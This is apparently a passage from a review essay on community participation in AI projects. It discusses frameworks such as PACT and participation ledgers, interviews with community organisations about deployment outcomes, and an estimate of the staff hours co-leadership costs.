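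The approach calls the things people value doing or being "functionings", and a capability is a real opportunity to achieve them. A tenant without a written lease may be legally free to complain about a broken boiler, but she lacks the capability if her landlord can evict her within days. Bondi and colleagues prefer this measure to total benefit because the total can rise while the worst-off lose. For example, predictive policing might make some residents safer but expose others to more unfair treatment, and Bondi and colleagues want the community to judge that trade-off.

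A project under PACT would go roughly as follows:

1. Researchers and their first partners list everyone the system will affect and try to recruit at least one person from each group, as a partner or on an advisory panel.
2. Together they choose the capabilities to work towards, with particular attention to what the most vulnerable people want. Some capabilities are "fertile", which means they help secure others, as reading helps people find work.
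3. They build the system, consulting the panel at agreed checkpoints.
4. The community judges the result by the capabilities it chose, and also looks for any that the system has damaged.

Partners receive money or other compensation for their time, and those who significantly influence the work receive authorship or another acknowledgement. Bondi and colleagues favour settling disputes by moderated deliberation rather than a simple vote, because a majority might approve, for example, a polluting factory that ruins life for the people beside it. They hope deliberation will lead to decisions that everyone can reasonably accept, and say that partners may have to end the project if it doesn't.

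PACT lets the community define what is good but restricts how it may do so, so the community's decision isn't enough by itself. Somebody also has to judge whether a minority's objection has received enough weight, and PACT doesn't give anyone that job. The restriction still seems right to me in the factory case.

PACT's firmest decision right is the power to end the project, which community representatives and researchers should both have from the beginning. This power is poorly suited to smaller disagreements, such as one over the choice of target variable. A partner who wants a different variable can threaten to leave, but PACT has no rule for who prevails if everybody stays. Bondi and colleagues draw on their own experience, including workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, but report no project run under PACT.

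### A ledger of who changed what

A partner with the power to leave still needs to know whether the engineers did what they promised. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger" for this, a machine-readable record that links people's contributions to changes in the system. The paper works through an invented example:

1. People at a planning workshop notice that an image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of a waterfront. A steward, who acts for the participants, records the prompt and the complaint, along with the terms of consent, reuse and pay.
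2. Engineers change the prompt template and add a rule for the output. They record the change and link it to the complaint.
3. They attach a repeatable test, made of fixed prompts and a scoring guide that participants defined. The model passes and goes into use.
4. The next version fails the same test. The steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until the engineers fix the fault and the model passes again.
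5. The people behind the test receive "participation credits", which the organisation using the system can turn into payment under its own policy.

The repeatable test is the best part of the design because it can catch the same fault years later, after everyone who attended the workshop has left. A remark made at a workshop may influence one version of a model but be forgotten when the next is built.

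The ledger's main weakness is that engineers write the entries about their own changes. A link between a complaint and a change records what they claim, and Mushkani doesn't present it as proof that one caused the other. Digital fingerprints on each entry can reveal later alterations, but not complaints that an engineer left out. Stewards could partly remedy this by co-signing changes or blocking releases that have no linked test. People might also write poor tests to earn credits, and a detailed record of who said what could expose participants to retaliation.

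A voucher only works within an organisation that has agreed to honour it. A city buying software could write that agreement into the contract, and the paper offers a template clause for this. Under the clause, the supplier must list active vouchers and say whether it is enforcing them, and it is in breach if it fails to deliver the ledger.

The paper reports no running project that has used the ledger. Mushkani checked sample entries against a technical schema and studied documents from four urban AI projects, three of which he had co-written papers about. The abstract calls these projects "deployed cases", but none of them used the ledger. They do show why one might be useful, since three of the four specified no terms for paying participants and none fully documented which contribution had led to which change. The projects may have done more than they wrote down.

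### Three organisations write their own data licences

Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, got closer to practice because their partners had real data to license. Three disability organisations had each agreed to assemble 400 annotated photographs to help AI better depict people with dwarfism or visual impairments. An international NGO recruited them for the project, whose staff included people from Microsoft Research. The organisations were paid for their time under contracts that also called for them to release the data openly, so they were left to decide mostly the terms.

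After an interview and a 90-minute group webinar on copyright, the project lead from each organisation spent an hour filling in a worksheet with a researcher. The lead first chose between two Creative Commons licences. Under CC0, the organisation gives up all control. CC BY-SA lets anyone reuse and adapt the material, even commercially, if they give credit and share their version on the same terms. The lead then added clauses on credit, permitted uses, prohibited uses and the organisation's values.

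All three organisations chose CC BY-SA but added different restrictions. A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments, many of whose members are children, had seen pictures of disabled people turned into memes. It allowed AI training but prohibited remixing or modifying the images. Another organisation allowed most uses but ruled out surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify people. The organisation for people with dwarfism barred media and for-profit companies, particularly those in pharmaceuticals and entertainment. It had long refused to help market treatments that would "correct" its members, and it didn't want their pictures used for circus acts or wrestling.

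These clauses are far more specific than a standard menu's options, but some contradict the underlying licence. CC BY-SA permits remixing, which the Kenyan organisation forbade, and commercial use, which the dwarfism organisation largely forbade. The paper's main text doesn't discuss either conflict. Someone who sees only "CC BY-SA" on a hosting site could reasonably assume that both uses are allowed. Even an engineer who reads the full Kenyan licence might not know whether cropping a photograph for training counts as modifying it. Creative Commons has standard terms that forbid commercial use or adaptation, but the worksheet didn't offer them as a starting point. A lawyer should probably review all three licences before anyone relies on them.

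The licences came out of a running project and cover real datasets, but Choksi and colleagues didn't study how they worked in use. The Kenyan project lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the hosting platform would check that they did. The researchers answer that licensing is only one part of data governance, and that platforms need ways to log access, record misuse and handle takedown requests.

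### Do formal rights matter when one side does the engineering?

*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participants need enforceable rights of audit, refusal and revision so that others can't use their involvement to deflect criticism. When participants don't control the technical work, some of these rights weaken much more than others.

Refusal requires the least expertise. Without understanding the model, the tenants' organisation can withhold its hotline records if it keeps them itself, and can decline a release if the system can't go live without its consent. *Provocation* (2024) suggests that contributors can even use their data to bargain, with a price based on what researchers would pay to stop them from disrupting the model. But it observes that many participatory projects give people no meaningful control over the datasets and models they contribute to.

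How well an organisation can audit an AI system depends on its access. If the engineers choose the test data, the organisation can check only the cases they selected. Checking the filings model's scores against court records, for example, would have revealed nothing wrong, but choosing some of the test cases would have exposed the gap. The Spanish-language Wikipedia editors could use their veto well partly because they ran their own audit.

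The right to demand changes is the hardest to enforce. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* proposes that communities be able to demand that developers retrain a health model when it conflicts with the community's own experience. But a development team that doesn't want to retrain the model can say that it would take six months, and a community partner without an engineer can't tell whether that is true. Paying the developers in instalments would help, as would an hour with an independent engineer.

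None of these works compares projects that had formal rights with similar projects that didn't. Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects records participation in governance for 72 of them, far more than for model training or development, so outsiders more often help oversee a system than build it. The atlas doesn't show how often they overruled the engineers. *Co-Producing AI* builds a community veto into its design but acknowledges that it hasn't examined how a veto would fit with an organisation's own accountability. A university legally responsible for research data, for instance, may not be free to do what its partner votes for.

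The closest thing to a test comes from inside the dwarfism organisation and doesn't involve AI. The board makes the binding decisions and has the final say over the annual conference, but the volunteer committee that runs the conference moved registration data to an independent website and data system that the board couldn't access. The board and staff have tried to reassert control, on the grounds that they are the ones legally bound to the organisation, but have had continuing difficulty, according to Choksi and colleagues. Their formal authority gave them a reason to demand the data back and a basis for negotiating, but not access to the system. A university's engineers would presumably be harder to control than fellow volunteers, because they have their own servers and employer.

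A veto can also lose force once volunteers depend on the list, because switching the model off may then hurt the tenants' organisation more than the university. I think this is the best reason for the agreement to give the organisation practical control as well as a veto. The organisation would hold the administrator's password and a copy of the data, pick some of the tests, and keep a visiting rota that works without the model.

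## What do community organisations report about working with AI teams?

Technology teams write most papers about AI for social good, so it is easier to learn what a partnership did for them than what it did for the community organisation. For *Come to us first*, Lin and her four co-authors interviewed the community organisations. They conducted 16 interviews about 14 projects, only two of which reached deployment, and they conclude that community organisations should co-lead these projects from the ideation stage onwards.

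### Who took part

The researchers searched English-language websites and reports for organisations that had taken part in AI projects, and emailed 50 of them. Fourteen replied, and further introductions brought the number of interviewees to 16. Lin spoke to each interviewee on Zoom for about an hour between August and October 2023. Each interview was mostly about one project, and two projects had two interviewees each, so the interviews covered 14 projects.

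"Community organisation" is a broad term here. Eight interviewees worked for international organisations, six for non-profits, one for a government agency and one independently. Their jobs ranged from field officer to chief technology officer, and their partners included universities, companies, volunteers and short fixed-term programmes.

The researchers learned little new after about 12 of their 16 interviews. They had probably heard most of the kinds of experience that similar people have, but the interviews can't show how common each kind is.

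### Three routes into a project

Lin and colleagues sort the interviewees into three groups. The seven Initiators had started the project on their organisation's behalf, by applying for a grant or a place on a programme, or by hiring a company. They often had a specific problem in mind and wanted a product at the end. One had hoped for at least a basic working version and asked what the point would be otherwise.

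The four Implementers joined because their employer assigned them to the project. They were often field officers or specialists who mediated between the technology team, their own managers and local people. Several hoped AI would take over some of their manual work, such as watching hours of video of dancing bees.

The five Strategists had agreed to a project that a technology team brought to them. They valued the contacts and new ideas, and some wanted the prestige, since working with a scientist from a famous university makes an organisation look more credible to funders.

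These labels describe people better than projects. In both projects with two interviewees, one was a Strategist and the other an Implementer. Colleagues could also want different things from the same project. An Implementer who worked on a language model for analysing policy documents had hoped for a proof of concept, while others in the organisation expected to upload documents, press a button and get a spreadsheet.

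The policy-document project is also an example of early involvement without authority. The organisation applied to a technology company for a grant and took part from the ideation stage, proposing several problems that AI might solve. But the company had the right to decide, and it chose a problem other than the one the organisation considered most important.

### What the organisations contributed

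The organisations supplied data that the technology teams couldn't have obtained by themselves. A Kenyan non-profit measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model that estimates grassland quality from remote sensing data. Another organisation, which wanted to estimate child malnutrition from images, had already gone through the expensive process of getting ethical approval to collect the images. Others wrote database queries and cleaned the data so that the engineers wouldn't have to.

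Community organisations also gave technology teams a way into communities that had little reason to trust outsiders. An Indian non-profit was testing a phone service that used AI to give mothers health information. The staff expected people to respond once they rolled it out, but earlier scams had made people wary of giving out their phone numbers, so the staff had to go and talk to them first.

Some of the organisations' work was technical. A summer team of data scientists and students built a Chilean government agency a model to rank environmental complaints by severity and relevance, and reported accuracy above 90%. The agency's project manager found this suspicious and asked whether the model was overfitting, meaning it had learned the quirks of its training examples and would do worse on new complaints. The manager said the students were brilliant but had never done machine learning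 in the real world. On another project, an environmental specialist had to tell the engineers whether an area shown as forest on their map was actually forest.

Despite this, interviewees tended to describe the technology team as the experts. The engineers did have skills that the organisations lacked, but Lin and colleagues think some interviewees also felt obliged to stress this to get funding. One New Zealand non-profit was working with a university on an Indigenous language, and its chief technology officer hesitated to name the non-profit as lead applicant for a grant because the university usually won. An organisation that steps back for this reason gives up the formal lead before the work begins, even if the university never asked it to.

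### How the goals shrank

The table lists the 14 projects, the group of each person interviewed about them, and the reported outcome.

| Project | Interviewee | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for farmers | Initiator | Deployment |
| Detecting election misinformation | Initiator | Deployment |
| Mapping places without internet | Initiator | Models for several countries, and a presentation |
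| Ranking environmental complaints | Initiator | A model, and a better understanding of the problem |
| Humanitarian data platform | Initiator | Slower than planned, with no finished platform |
| Estimating grassland quality | Initiator | Technical support ended with the funding, after a year |
| Estimating child malnutrition | Initiator | No deployment |
| Predicting crop prices | Strategist and Implementer | No deployment |
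| Mapping bee activity | Strategist and Implementer | No workable model after a year, but publications |
| Predicting trade disruption after disasters | Strategist | No deployment |
| Predicting migration | Strategist | No deployment; the partners disagreed over selling or adapting the software |
| Indigenous language model | Strategist | Publications, but no adoption by the community |
| Analysing policy documents | Implementer | A publication, after three months of support |
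| Health information for mothers | Implementer | A field test |

Three projects ended mainly in publications. The policy-document team published a paper on its model, but the organisation never used the model because the grant ended after three months. The bee project had a year, which wasn't enough for such a difficult task, but the researchers and students could still publish. In the language project, the non-profit cared about how many Indigenous people used the model, and its chief technology officer said publication was "not a priority for us".

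A university team can count a paper as a success even if nobody uses the model. One Strategist explained that research labs stop once the paper is finished because research is their goal. Researchers have their own account of why they stop there. Technology teams also tended to judge success by accuracy, which helps to get a paper published, while their partners judged it by what the tool let people do.

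Many interviewees blamed short grants. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) examined this subject through funding documents. The manager of the humanitarian platform described how funding also created a "perverse incentive" to include whatever the donor wanted to see, which could produce a platform that nobody in the field would use.

As projects fell behind, people lowered their expectations. The same manager had expected a finished platform by the time of the interview, but by then talked about how much one learns along the way. The manager in Chile had wanted something in production but got a clearer idea of the agency's problem. The Kenyan non-profit found the partnership useful for exchanging ideas but "insufficient for actually building anything of real substance". The publicity could still help its next funding application.

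Lin and colleagues call these "diminished goals". The term fits the people who wanted a product and came to value the lessons, but it fits the person who mapped places without internet less well, because that person valued continuous learning and had joined partly to try something new. Some interviewees may also have described their partners favourably because they would need them for the next grant, although the researchers promised them anonymity.

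### The two tools that people used

An international organisation in Colombia started the farmers' chatbot and developed it with a university. The chatbot answers farmers' requests for information, which reduced the staff's manual work. The organisation's project manager said that without training "the solution dies", and the organisation insisted that the university train its staff. The staff were able to run and maintain the chatbot after the university left.

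The election tool began with the clear goal of tracking misinformation and detecting hate speech online. The international organisation behind it considered several kinds of partnership and chose to hire a software company, expecting this to offer the most flexibility and autonomy. The company customised a platform that government agencies used to detect misinformation during elections.

The model was a linear regression, an old statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The project manager called it "simple" and contrasted it with high-end tools that need highly trained analysts. The manager said that too often the important thing is "to have AI in the title". Because the organisation helped choose the solution, it could settle for a model that was good enough to use, even though it would have been hard to publish as an advance in AI.

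### What the organisations asked for

Lin and colleagues group the interviewees' wishes for future projects under three headings:

- A relationship before a project. Technology teams should ask what an organisation needs before they choose a problem or a method.
- Co-leadership. The organisation should help lead the project throughout, including the decision on whether AI suits the problem.
- Training. Staff should learn enough to use and maintain the system after the technology team has gone.

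The interviewees differed more than these headings suggest. One wanted research institutes to come early, without a plan, and decide together what to study. Another, who worked with refugees, wanted companies to stay away until the organisation contacted them, because refugees are "not guinea pigs". The officer from New Zealand said "we are the leaders" and that they should be in charge of how the technologies are developed and used, which goes further than co-leadership.

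The study doesn't specify which decisions an organisation would need to control to co-lead. A partnership could follow its advice by setting up a steering group that votes on the model's release, or by holding monthly meetings where the university makes the decisions.

### Data co-liberation

The principle that Lin and colleagues propose for future partnerships is more specific. "Data co-liberation" comes from D'Ignazio and Klein (2020), in *Data Feminism*, a book about power in data science. They define co-liberation as a state in which people from dominant and minoritised groups work together to free themselves from oppressive systems. ("Minoritised" means that a more powerful group has devalued or disadvantaged them.) They contrast it with "data for good", a label they find vague because it leaves open whose good is meant and who maintains the database after the volunteers leave. A co-liberation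 project has seven features:

- Members of minoritised groups, working in community, lead it.
- They also manage its money and other resources.
- The community owns and governs the data.
- Community members check the numerical analysis against what they know.
- Data scientists act as facilitators and guides.
- The plan includes teaching people to work with data.
- The plan also includes building solidarity and shared understanding in the community.

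One of the book's examples doesn't involve AI. In 2013, Groundwork Somerville, an urban farming non-profit, was setting up its first farm, and passers-by were stealing the vegetables. It approached Rahul and Emily Bhargava, who make murals based on data. Teenagers from the non-profit's employment programme studied figures on unused land, harvests and food donations, then helped paint a mural explaining what the farm was for. The non-profit had identified the need, and the teenagers learned the data well enough to explain it to the mayor.

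According to the book, community members should learn to maintain the system, and the outsiders should learn how much they don't know about the place. Lin and colleagues' suggestions for technology teams include applying for non-academic grants jointly with the partner so that neither is officially the leader. They also cite the Data Against Feminicide project, whose team chose not to apply for large grants early on so that it could put relationships first.

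D'Ignazio and Klein want members of minoritised groups to lead data co-liberation, but half of Lin's interviewees worked for international organisations. Such an organisation could co-lead a project with a university without the farmers or refugees concerned deciding anything. The book's reviewer in American Scientist (2021) also wanted more on Indigenous data sovereignty, meaning an Indigenous community's right to control data about its members. That material might have been the most useful part of the book for the language project in New Zealand.

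D'Ignazio co-wrote the book and the interview study, and the researchers used the book's principles to frame their questions. They were looking for differences in power, so it is unsurprising that they found some. But the interview questions were open-ended, and the details people gave, such as a company choosing the wrong idea or a grant ending after three months, don't depend on the book's theory.

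### Did co-leadership get the two tools into use?

Lin and colleagues report that both projects that reached deployment had all three things interviewees asked for, but their own descriptions only partly support this. The chatbot comes closest, since the organisation started the project, helped choose the solution and obtained training. But its manager traced the project to the organisation's constant search for new things, which isn't quite the same as a need. For the election tool, the paper describes a clear need and a good deal of control, but no training and no relationship with the company before the organisation hired it. Choosing a simple model may have made training less necessary.

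The other 12 projects are a bigger problem for the argument. If many of them also had a good relationship, shared leadership and training, those factors can't explain why only two tools reached deployment. The paper doesn't record all three factors for each project. It does report that the Kenyan non-profit lacked training and engineering support, but the Chilean agency had nothing in production even though it brought its own problem to the summer programme and guided the technical work.

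The paper allows a rough comparison of deployment by type of interviewee. Of the seven projects where the interviewee was an Initiator, two reached deployment. None of the other seven projects did. Those were represented by nine Implementers and Strategists, four of whom shared two projects. A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

If chance alone decided which two of the 14 projects succeeded, both successes would fall in the same group, either the seven Initiators' projects or the other seven, about 46% of the time. Whichever group the first success is in, six of the remaining 13 projects are in that group too, which gives odds of 6/13. A two-sided Fisher exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives the same result (p ≈ 0.46). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance.

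With only two successes across two groups of seven, no result could have come close to the 5% significance level. To reach it, at least five of the Initiators' projects would have had to reach deployment, with none in the other group. The sample is therefore too small to tell whether starting a project makes a difference.

The count also depends on some debatable classifications. The organisation behind the policy-document model applied for its own grant, so it arguably began the project, although its interviewee was an Implementer. It is unclear from the paper who began the health service for mothers. If both projects are counted as organisation-led, the comparison becomes two out of nine against none out of five, and p rises to about 0.51. The health service had reached mothers in a field test. If that counted as deployment, the original comparison would be two out of seven against one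 out of seven.

Other differences between the projects fit the outcomes about equally well. Both tools that reached deployment belonged to international organisations. Eight of the 14 projects had an interviewee from such an organisation, and two of those eight produced a deployed tool, compared with none of the other six (p ≈ 0.47). An international organisation may have more money and technical staff than a local non-profit, and either could help a tool survive.

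The most useful comparison may be between the election tool and the grassland model. In both cases, the organisation started the project and, according to the paper, hired its technical help directly. The election project produced a simple model that government agencies used. The grassland project tried to estimate grassland quality from remote sensing data, which is probably harder, and lost its technical support when the money ran out. If leadership mattered here, it may have helped by letting the first organisation choose an easier method.

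An organisation can start a project without co-leading it. The Chilean agency proposed the problem, but the programme matched the agency with a team and limited the work to three months. The humanitarian organisation started its platform, but the donor influenced what went into it. Lin and colleagues don't record who could stop each project, control its data or approve its release, so nobody can use their study to compare co-led projects with the rest. The interviews are much better evidence of what organisations want and how they lost influence than of what would have happened if they had kept it.

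### The missing projects, and the years since

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they probably found projects with more publicity than most, which may also have had more resources or better results. They looked only for projects that were complete or still running, so they would have missed any that the partners had abandoned. Both limitations could make two out of 14 too high for the field as a whole. But some of the unfinished projects may have been deployed after the interviews. The 36 organisations that didn't reply could shift the figure either way, since people who had a bad experience may be keener to talk about it or may prefer to forget it.

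The researchers interviewed neither the technology teams nor the end beneficiaries, so we don't know whether a company had a good reason for choosing its partner's second-favourite idea, or what the farmers thought of the chatbot. For most projects, there is also only one person's account. That person may remember having had more control than they did if the project succeeded, and has an obvious reason to blame the grant if it failed.

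The interviews also took place before most of the sector used generative AI. Civil Society's *Quarter of charities use AI in day-to-day operations, says report* found that 27 of 100 British charities polled in 2023 were using AI in their daily work. Its *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* reports that adoption has continued since then and that 44% of charities take no action to manage AI risks.

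An organisation can now draft and summarise text with an ordinary chatbot, without a technology team. It could probably use one to analyse its policy documents too, without a grant or three months of student labour. That makes it easier to leave a partner who won't share decisions. Chatbots would make less difference to the grassland project or the health service, where somebody would still have to measure the grass and persuade mothers to give their phone numbers.

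## What does co-leadership cost, and who can afford it?

Staff spent time measuring grass and winning over wary mothers, and co-leading a project takes even more of their time. The practical case against co-leadership is that small organisations lack the time, money and skills for it, and that waiting for a partner slows engineers down.

Most of the evidence on cost comes from researchers. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people, mostly academics in the United States, for about 40 minutes each. The team found the interviewees through papers at AI conferences. The study covers 38 projects, 33 discussed by interviewees and five of the team's own. The team did not interview the partner organisations, so the burdens described below are those that researchers noticed while working with them.

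### Work outside the job description

Staff at a partner organisation usually take on an AI project on top of their existing jobs. One interviewee pointed out that they "aren't getting paid for this". One of the paper's authors had relied on unpaid volunteers across a 12-hour time difference, which slowed coordination so much that several projects became unsustainable.

The burden that research partnerships place on non-profits predates AI. *Enhancing Reentry Support Programs Through Digital Literacy Integration*, a 2024 paper on technology research with community partners, summarises earlier criticism that such partnerships create labour and emotional strain for non-profits while mostly serving the academics.

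The obvious way to cover the costs of co-leadership is to pay community organisations. The *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* includes a "No Free Labor" principle, under which community members receive money or other resources, and credit in a form they value. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues wanted project budgets to cover the organisation's coordinating work as well as participants' time.

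Payment doesn't always solve the problem, though. One of Majumdar's interviewees gave wildlife organisations grants to hire people to maintain a system, but the organisations couldn't keep it running without more technical support than the interviewee's students could provide. Money also can't easily replace the person who knows the work. If only one employee of the tenants' organisation understands the hotline records, a grant can pay for someone else to answer the phone while that employee explains the records to the engineers, but the replacement will do it less well.

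People also leave. Many partners depend on volunteers or short-term staff, and an interviewee warned that teaching "a couple of people doesn't mean it's going to stick". Students graduate too, so a project can lose the people who understood it on both sides.

Researchers often look for a "champion", somebody in the organisation who gives them feedback and can put the system into use. One researcher found this easiest when the champion had training in economics, game theory or probability. Few small charities can offer someone with that training. A champion may also leave, or may not speak for colleagues. On one wildlife project, a senior official was enthusiastic about AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns.

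### Delays, and who causes them

Data caused some of the longest delays. One team spent about half a year finding out what data its partner had. The partner thought it had the data the project needed, but realised after several months that it had never collected them. Another researcher spent a year persuading an organisation to share its data, and had to send a student there as an intern. Lawyers can also take months to review agreements on data use.

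Not all of this is due to shared authority. A partner that only supplies data can cause the same delays, since the engineers need its records whether or not it has a vote. The first team might even have saved some of its six months if, during ideation, it had asked the people who fill in the records.

Delays are especially harmful to doctoral students. One interviewee observed that their peers can publish three papers a year, while a student on a social project may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper. But academic publishing also wastes researchers' time. One researcher recalled spending a lot of effort on unnecessary technical improvements so that reviewers would accept applied work, and one of the paper's authors had added trivial theorems for the same reason. Some conferences now have separate tracks for this research, which should help.

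Researchers have found ways to make the wait easier. Their most common advice was to start with "quick wins", such as a simple analysis that answers a question the partner already has. One team delivers a chart or other easy-to-understand interface within three months to keep its partner interested. Some professors give the engineering to master's and undergraduate students so that doctoral students can concentrate on research.

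Giving a partner more control can also get a system into use. One researcher's partner was unsure what a new system would do and asked for control over its outputs and settings, so the team built an elaborate interface. Once the partner trusted the results, it no longer needed most of the controls, but the researcher thought it would never have deployed the system without them. The extra engineering seems to have been worthwhile, although this rests on one person's guess, and control over settings is much less than control over a project's aims.

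Maintenance is harder to pay for. The same researcher estimated that the software engineering for a very sophisticated deployment would cost millions of dollars, more than a university could afford. That estimate may already be out of date, because AI can now write much of the code. AI does less to shorten the wait for a data agreement or free up a charity's staff, so these probably account for a growing share of the time and money a project needs.

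### How many projects reached deployment?

An appendix to the paper gives the status of all 38 projects. By my count, 23 were deployed (61%), 10 were not, three were still in research and development, and two had reached only a pilot or been used in advocacy.

That is a much better record than the two in 14 that Lin and colleagues found, but the samples differ. Majumdar's team looked for experienced, published researchers, who are more likely to have had a success to discuss. All five safety and security projects, whose users included the US Coast Guard and the federal air marshals, were deployed, compared with eight of the 15 in public health. Large public agencies can presumably spare staff more easily than a charity can, but one interviewee worked on four of the five security projects, so the skill of a single research group may also explain the result. Without the security projects, 18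 of 33 were deployed, or 55%.

"Deployed" can also mean less than it seems to. The appendix lists an HIV prevention programme for homeless young people as deployed, but social work researchers supplied the labour at the drop-in centres. Its developer said a partner, apparently in this project, would have welcomed more of the programme but couldn't have provided it alone. Another project listed as deployed covers locust and irrigation forecasts in East Africa, but the paper reports elsewhere that work on locust forecasting stopped after a sceptical official saw the proof of concept.

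The paper's introduction gives a much gloomier figure, that 72% of projects never leave research and development. It cites *AI for social good* (Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues, 2024), a report by the consultancy McKinsey. But the 72% in that report is a share of surveyed experts, not a project failure rate. McKinsey surveyed about 60 experts, and roughly 43 of them said that most efforts so far had focused on research and innovation rather than adoption and scaling.

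Two other figures changed meaning in the same way. Majumdar and colleagues write that the number of projects grew from 170 to over 600, but Bankhwal and colleagues were counting use cases, meaning types of problem that AI might help with. Bankhwal and colleagues also found that 55% of grants were for $250,000 or less, which Majumdar and colleagues report as 55% of projects.

The McKinsey report also gives a more encouraging figure, that 492 of its 600 use cases, or 82%, had been deployed at least once. A use case counts if one system works anywhere in the world, however many others failed, so this isn't a success rate either. Neither figure measures how likely a charity's own project is to reach deployment.

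### Finding a partner, or doing without one

Some of the effort goes into finding people and organisations to work with before a project begins. Of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 22 recruited people through organisations, 17 through channels such as social media, websites and posters, 10 through personal networks and six at events, with some using several methods. All five researchers they interviewed relied heavily on people they already knew. One interviewee's colleague wrote to dozens of local non-profits without knowing anyone there, and none of them started a collaboration.

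Intermediaries can shorten the search. They are often academics in fields such as social work or medicine who have known an organisation for years. In the HIV project, the social work team already had a long partnership with the drop-in centres, so it could recruit young people and use the centres' rooms. But one of Majumdar's interviewees worried that newcomers without such contacts would find it harder to get in. Small charities unknown to academics presumably face the same difficulty.

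The interviewee whose colleague had written to dozens of non-profits also questioned whether the search is worth it. Computer scientists build careers on technical contributions, and a partnership may use little of their expertise while adding meetings, field tests and fundraising. The interviewee suggested that researchers who want to do good without this extra work might achieve more by working on open-source software, which anyone can use and adapt.

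This is a reasonable argument for tools that many organisations need in much the same form, such as transcription software. One good tool could help thousands of charities, while a partnership may take years to help one. The argument is weaker for problems that depend on local detail. One of Majumdar's interviewees said that a system built for one place can't simply be copied to another. A free eviction model would be little use to the tenants' organisation if it predicted only court filings.

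The argument also covers only the researcher's hours, but somebody at the charity still has to choose the tool, install it and check that it works. Nobody in Kim's study measured the good done per hour by either route, so the claim is one experienced researcher's opinion. Still, it is a reason for anyone proposing a partnership to explain why an existing tool wouldn't do.

### What organisations can spare in 2026

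Namaste Data's *AI EQUITY PROJECT 2026* (2026) surveyed 880 organisations, mainly in the United States and Canada, from 1 May to 30 July. Nearly 70% reported some use of AI, but only 12% said organisation-wide practices guided it. Twenty-one per cent had a formal process for deciding who would be accountable if AI caused harm.

Many of these organisations get AI cheaply. Free or consumer accounts were the most common source, at 36%, and 22% had staff who paid for AI themselves without being reimbursed. Only 10% had a grant specifically for AI. Almost half (49%) said they would want funding to cover staff training, and 23% chose ways to involve their communities in decisions about AI.

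The survey's introduction gives its dates, countries and topics, but doesn't explain how Namaste Data found the organisations. The percentages are best read as describing only those that answered, which may be more interested in AI than most. One of the page's headline figures is that AI's impact is "unclear" for 57%, but the question was about obstacles to getting AI funding, and these organisations chose difficulty in measuring impact.

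A second survey, NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Its respondents also selected themselves, because the invitation was open to anyone who worked in a non-profit and asked others to forward it. Bridgespan's *Choosing Your AI Path* reports that 8% of the 340 people who answered the question said their organisation had a formal one- to two-year plan for AI, and 4% of 722 thought AI was meaningfully integrated into their work.

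Both surveys are mostly about using AI, which requires much less than co-leading a project to build it. An employee can open a free chatbot account in minutes, but an organisation needs a position on AI, and somebody with the authority to apply it, before it can approve a data licence or the release of a model. If only 12% of organisations have shared practices for the tools they already use, most would have to settle some of this before the first steering group meeting.

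### How many hours would it take?

None of these studies counts the hours a partner spends, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the tenants' organisation has three full-time employees and co-leads an 18-month project on the terms described earlier, with three of the six seats on the steering group. Every figure in the table is an assumption. Data work takes six months, which is how long one of Majumdar's interviewees spent finding out what data existed. A working day is 7.5 hours.

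| Task | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Project meetings | One person, one hour a week for 78 weeks, plus an hour to prepare and follow up | 156 |
| Steering group | Three people, 18 monthly meetings of two hours, plus an hour's reading for each | 162 |
| Agreements | Four documents, 15 hours each | 60 |
| Data | Four hours a week for 26 weeks to find, explain and anonymise records | 104 |
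| Choosing and running tests | Two people, four days each | 60 |
| Pilot | Six hours a week for 13 weeks | 78 |
| Meetings with tenants | Four meetings, 25 hours each to arrange and run | 100 |
| Training | Two people, four days each, and the same for one replacement | 90 |
| Total | | 810 |

This comes to a little over 10 hours a week. If a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year after holidays, that is about a third of one post, or 11% of the organisation's staff time. The same work would take about 1% of staff time at a charity with 30 employees and about a third at a charity with one. The estimate leaves out the search for a partner, the grant application, the volunteers' visits and any maintenance after the 18 months.

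The total falls to about 520 hours if project meetings are fortnightly, the steering group meets every two months, the data work takes three months, two meetings with tenants are enough and nobody leaves. It rises to about 1,250 hours if the data work takes a day a week for a year and a second employee attends the project meetings.

At $40 an hour, including overheads, 810 hours would cost $32,400. That is 13% of a $250,000 grant, which a funder could reasonably pay, but 32% of a $100,000 grant. More than half of the grants in the McKinsey report were for $250,000 or less, so in many projects paying for the partner's time would leave less money for the engineers' salaries.

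The organisation would have to do much of this work even if it had no authority. Meetings, data, the pilot and training take 528 hours. The steering group, agreements and tests take the other 282 hours, about 35% of the total, and an advisory partner would still need some of those agreements. Without a vote, the organisation would therefore save at most 282 hours, and it would have no say over what the work is for.

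A very small charity could save time by holding only a few important rights and attending fewer meetings. If the steering group met every two months, exercising those rights would take about 200 hours, including the agreements and tests, or under three hours a week. The charity would still have to supply the data, and if it skipped the weekly meetings, it would be voting on work it knew mainly from the engineers' summaries. I would cut steering group meetings before tests, because the tests give the charity its own evidence about whether the system works.

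## What have community-led projects produced?

Staff at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, once held back a new speech recognition model because, unlike the old one, it could not reliably spell words spoken in the local accent. They did this even though the new model made fewer mistakes overall. Te Hiku could make that decision because it owns the model, employs the people who build it and runs its own tests. Most community groups that have produced something with AI had much less control, including some whose projects are labelled "community-centred".

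### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

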